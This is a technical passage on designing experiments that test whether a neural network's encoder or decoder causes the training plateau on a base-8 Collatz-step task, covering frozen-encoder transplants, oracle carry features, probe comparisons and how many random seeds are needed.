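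A lower bound can't rank two encoders that both miss the target. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines a measure that can be computed for a dataset of any size. It adds up the predictor's losses during training and subtracts the total the same examples would have if each had the final test loss. This would give a number for every cell, but a decoder that learns nothing has the same loss throughout, so its excess is close to zero. A useless encoder could therefore appear to leave the decoder little to learn.

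For 1,000 integers, where the original joint run took about 44,000 steps, the two hypotheses predict roughly these costs:

| Frozen encoder | Decoder hypothesis | Encoder hypothesis | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converged | About 40,000 steps | A few thousand | October: a few thousand. April: more than 24,000 |
| Plateau, step 20,000 | About 40,000 steps | Well over 40,000, or never | June: 65% to 80%, so not reached. October: none |
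| Random | Well over 40,000, or never | Well over 40,000, or never | October: not reached |

A third possible pattern is that a new decoder learns within a few thousand steps from either the converged or the plateau encoder. That would mean the original decoder had got stuck in a poor solution. The decoder would still be the bottleneck, and restarting it would fix the problem.

### Learning rates, schedules and labels

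The April and October versions both used a converged base-8 encoder, but their training times differ by a large factor, so something else in the set-up must greatly affect training speed.

October's experiments used a single learning rate for all conditions, but the best rate for a decoder on a frozen encoder may differ from the best rate for an encoder and decoder trained together. Each cell should therefore get its own small learning-rate search. The search should use different seeds and validation integers from the final runs, so that one lucky run can't determine both the rate and the result.

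Results are comparable across cells only if every cell uses the same learning-rate schedule. If the rate falls to zero over training, a run planned for 1,000 steps will have settled by step 1,000, while one planned for 200,000 steps will still be making large updates at that point. The simplest choice is a constant rate after a short warm-up.

A trained encoder also carries information from the labels it was trained on. Training the new decoder on the same 1,000 integers keeps the total number of labelled integers at 1,000, but the encoder may have partly memorised those answers, and the decoder could then learn to rely on information that the vectors for test integers lack. A second group of decoders could train on 1,000 different integers, with joint runs on all 2,000 as their baseline. If the encoders rank in the same order with both groups, neither the extra labels nor memorisation explains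 the ranking.

### Giving the decoder the right features

Even a converged encoder is an imperfect substitute for a good one, because nobody knows exactly what its vectors contain. An oracle test avoids this problem by replacing the encoder with hand-built features that the experimenter knows are correct. If the decoder is slow to use good features, much of the delay should remain even with these features.

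Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, ran a test of this kind on addition modulo 113. They trained a feed-forward network on a quarter of all pairs and changed only how it received the numbers:

| Representation of each number | Delay before generalisation? |
|---|---|
| One-hot vector | Yes |
| Vector from a general text-embedding model | Yes |
| Binary digits | No sharp delay, gradual improvement |
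| Cosines and sines at chosen frequencies | No, fits and generalises together |

The cosines and sines are the features that trained networks build for this task. When the network had them from the start, the rest of it easily learned to use them. Representing numbers as binary digits did not remove the sharp transition on modular multiplication, so a representation that helps with one operation may not help with another.

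For the Collatz step, the natural features are the carries. Here is what each position could hold for 173, which is 255 in base 8, with a zero added at the front to make room for a longer answer:

| | Added zero | First digit | Middle digit | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input digit | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Parity of n | Odd | Odd | Odd | Odd |
| Incoming carry | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Answer digit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

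With the first three rows, each answer digit is the last base-8 digit of three times the input digit plus the carry. There are only 24 combinations of digit and carry, and each would appear many times in 1,000 integers. For even inputs, the carry row would instead record whether the digit to the left is odd. The decoder would still have to find the right position, skip any leading zero and write the digits in order.

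The test should measure the decoder cost at four levels: digits alone, digits with parity, digits with parity and carries, and the finished answer. These measurements would also help interpret the real encoders. If the decoder cost were close to that of digits with parity for the plateau encoder, and close to that of digits with parity and carries for the converged one, the carries would be a likely candidate for what the encoder learned in between. One could check this by attaching the correct carries to the plateau encoder's vectors and measuring the decoder cost again.

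Two controls are necessary. First, the hand-built vectors should have the same dimension and typical length as real ones, since scale alone can change how fast a network learns. Second, the decoder should also be trained on a set of hand-built vectors with the carries shuffled between integers. If it learned equally fast with the wrong carries, the benefit would have come from the format of the vectors rather than the carry information.

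Removing the delay this way would show that a decoder can quickly use good features, but not that the encoder normally has to supply them, because a decoder might learn to compute carries itself.

Xu and colleagues also found that a model can learn useful features even if it is often wrong. On a simple classification task, they trained a network with three hidden units, which they proved can't exceed 75% accuracy. A larger network that started from the smaller network's learned input features generalised without delay. A Collatz encoder could also be good enough while the model's answers are mostly wrong. But the larger network could keep adjusting the features, whereas a frozen plateau encoder has to be good enough as it is.

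### Models with a single stack

A decoder-only model has no separate encoder to freeze. The closest equivalent is to compare a linear probe with the output head on the same final hidden state, at the position where the model writes its answer. Khoshnoodi and Bargal's video-counting study is the best published template, and it includes two further checks worth copying. First, they trained a probe on shuffled labels, and its average error was 6.57, no better than guessing. Second, they compared the probe and the output head clip by clip. For Cosmos-Reason2 on real videos, the probe was closer to the true count by 1.42 repetitions on average, with a 95% interval from 1.29 to 1.54.

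The test should also include the same probe on an untrained network, inputs drawn at random rather than chosen for the model's errors, and the model's usual answer format. A model that solves the task is another useful control. Venkatesh tested five models on counting repeated words, and two succeeded. At each depth, he measured the probe's R² and how far the right answer's score exceeded a wrong answer's. Both measures stayed high in the two successful models, but the probe also did well in the three that failed. High probe accuracy therefore can't by itself identify a model with a readout problem.

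If the probe beats the head, researchers can retrain only the head's rows for the possible answers, as Garcia did, to test whether the head could have given the right answer. Patching can then test whether the model uses the quantity. Darade and Thorat used the same correctly answered source prompts for all three kinds of donor, so differences between prompts could not explain why only one kind of donor changed the answer.

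### From results to conclusions

In the table below, "fast" means the decoder's training time is well below the ordinary delay, and "slow" means it is about as long or longer. Every row applies to the small training set when the random encoder is slow. If the random encoder is also fast, the experiment can't distinguish between the hypotheses.

| Fresh decoder, converged encoder | Fresh decoder, plateau encoder | Continuing from step 20,000 | Conclusion |
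|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Slow | Training only the encoder ends the plateau | The encoder is the bottleneck |
| Slow | Equally slow | Training only the decoder ends the plateau on time | The decoder is the bottleneck because it learns slowly |
| Fast | Fast | Training only the decoder leaves it on the plateau | The decoder is the bottleneck because it is stuck |
| Fast | Fast | Training only the decoder ends the plateau early | Neither part alone: changes in the encoder were slowing the decoder |
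| Fast | Slow | Only training both parts ends the plateau | Neither part alone: each must adapt to the other |
| Slow | Much slower | Any result | Neither part alone: both contribute to the delay |

The published base-8 results fill only part of the grid:

| Frozen encoder | Fresh decoder | Rewound decoder | Converged decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | October: 27% | Empty | Empty |
| Plateau | June: 65% to 80%. October, step 2,000 only: 30.3% after 1,000 steps | Empty | Empty |
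| Converged | October: 96% | April, from step 2,000: 62.0% to 97.6% | The finished model |

With 50,000 integers, the only published results are for fresh decoders trained on random and converged encoders, and those two tie. None of the three versions includes results for continuing to train only the encoder or only the decoder from the middle of the plateau.

October's results rule out the second row of the decision table, because decoders learned quickly from a converged encoder. They also count against the third and fourth rows, because a fresh decoder did badly on the encoder from step 2,000. But that encoder comes from the start of the plateau, and 1,000 steps is a short trial. The evidence therefore favours the first or fifth row, and the continuations would distinguish between them.

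April's decoder transplants are relevant to that choice. All three runs that combined a frozen, finished decoder with a new encoder declined or stalled. If the decoder were the slow part, supplying a finished one should have helped, yet Gomezjurado counted these failures as support for the decoder hypothesis. They are not strong evidence for the encoder hypothesis either, because a new encoder may be unable to find the layout of vectors that the frozen decoder requires. The fifth row describes this kind of mutual adaptation.

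### How many seeds?

Three or five runs per cell can easily mislead. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two algorithms on a simulated running task with five seeds each. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variation, gave p = 0.031 even though the algorithms performed equally well.

For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 5% level, each condition needs about

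N = 7.85 (s₁² + s₂²) / δ²

runs, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between runs. April's three encoder transplants ended at 92.4%, 54.4% and 93.6%, a standard deviation of 22 points. The runs from scratch had a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Detecting a 10-point difference would therefore take about 41 seeds per condition, and a 20-point difference about ten or eleven.

Even these figures may understate the number of seeds required. Colas and colleagues warn that estimates from small pilot samples tend to be too low. With three normally distributed runs, the estimated standard deviation is below the true one 63% of the time.

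The runs may not be normally distributed either. The mean of the three transplants is 80%, but none of them scored close to that. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a successful group and a failing one, even when scored by a continuous loss. Reporting the share of runs that succeed, their average score, and every individual score is more informative than reporting only the overall mean. Comparing success rates also takes many runs, about 30 per condition to distinguish 90% from 60%.

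Each replicate should have its own training integers and its own encoder, because training several decoders on the same encoder can understate how much independent runs vary. In June, five rewound decoders on one converged encoder all finished between 95.9% and 98.6%, whereas April's rewinds differed by 36 points between data seeds.

Detecting a large effect takes far fewer seeds. In June's transfer from base 24 to base 2, the worst of six transplants scored 69.9% and the best of six runs from scratch scored 52.0%. If the two conditions were equivalent, complete separation like this would occur only about 0.2% of the time. With three runs each, as in October, it would occur 10% of the time, though a gap of 69 points is large enough to be convincing anyway.

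A rank test such as Mann-Whitney suits comparisons of how much training the decoder needs to reach 90%, because runs that never reach it can be ranked last. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) estimated the test's power by resampling noisy results from another field. The test detected a 1.5-fold difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. For the converged encoder, the Collatz hypotheses predict about a tenfold difference in the training needed, so ten independent runs per cell should be ample unless the amount of training varies far more than those results did.

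The full grid has 18 cells, and 18 comparisons at the 5% significance level would produce about one false positive on average if there were no real differences. Colas and colleagues recommend a stricter level when making many comparisons. Naming the main comparison in advance would also help. It should be between a fresh decoder trained on the plateau encoder and one trained on the converged encoder.
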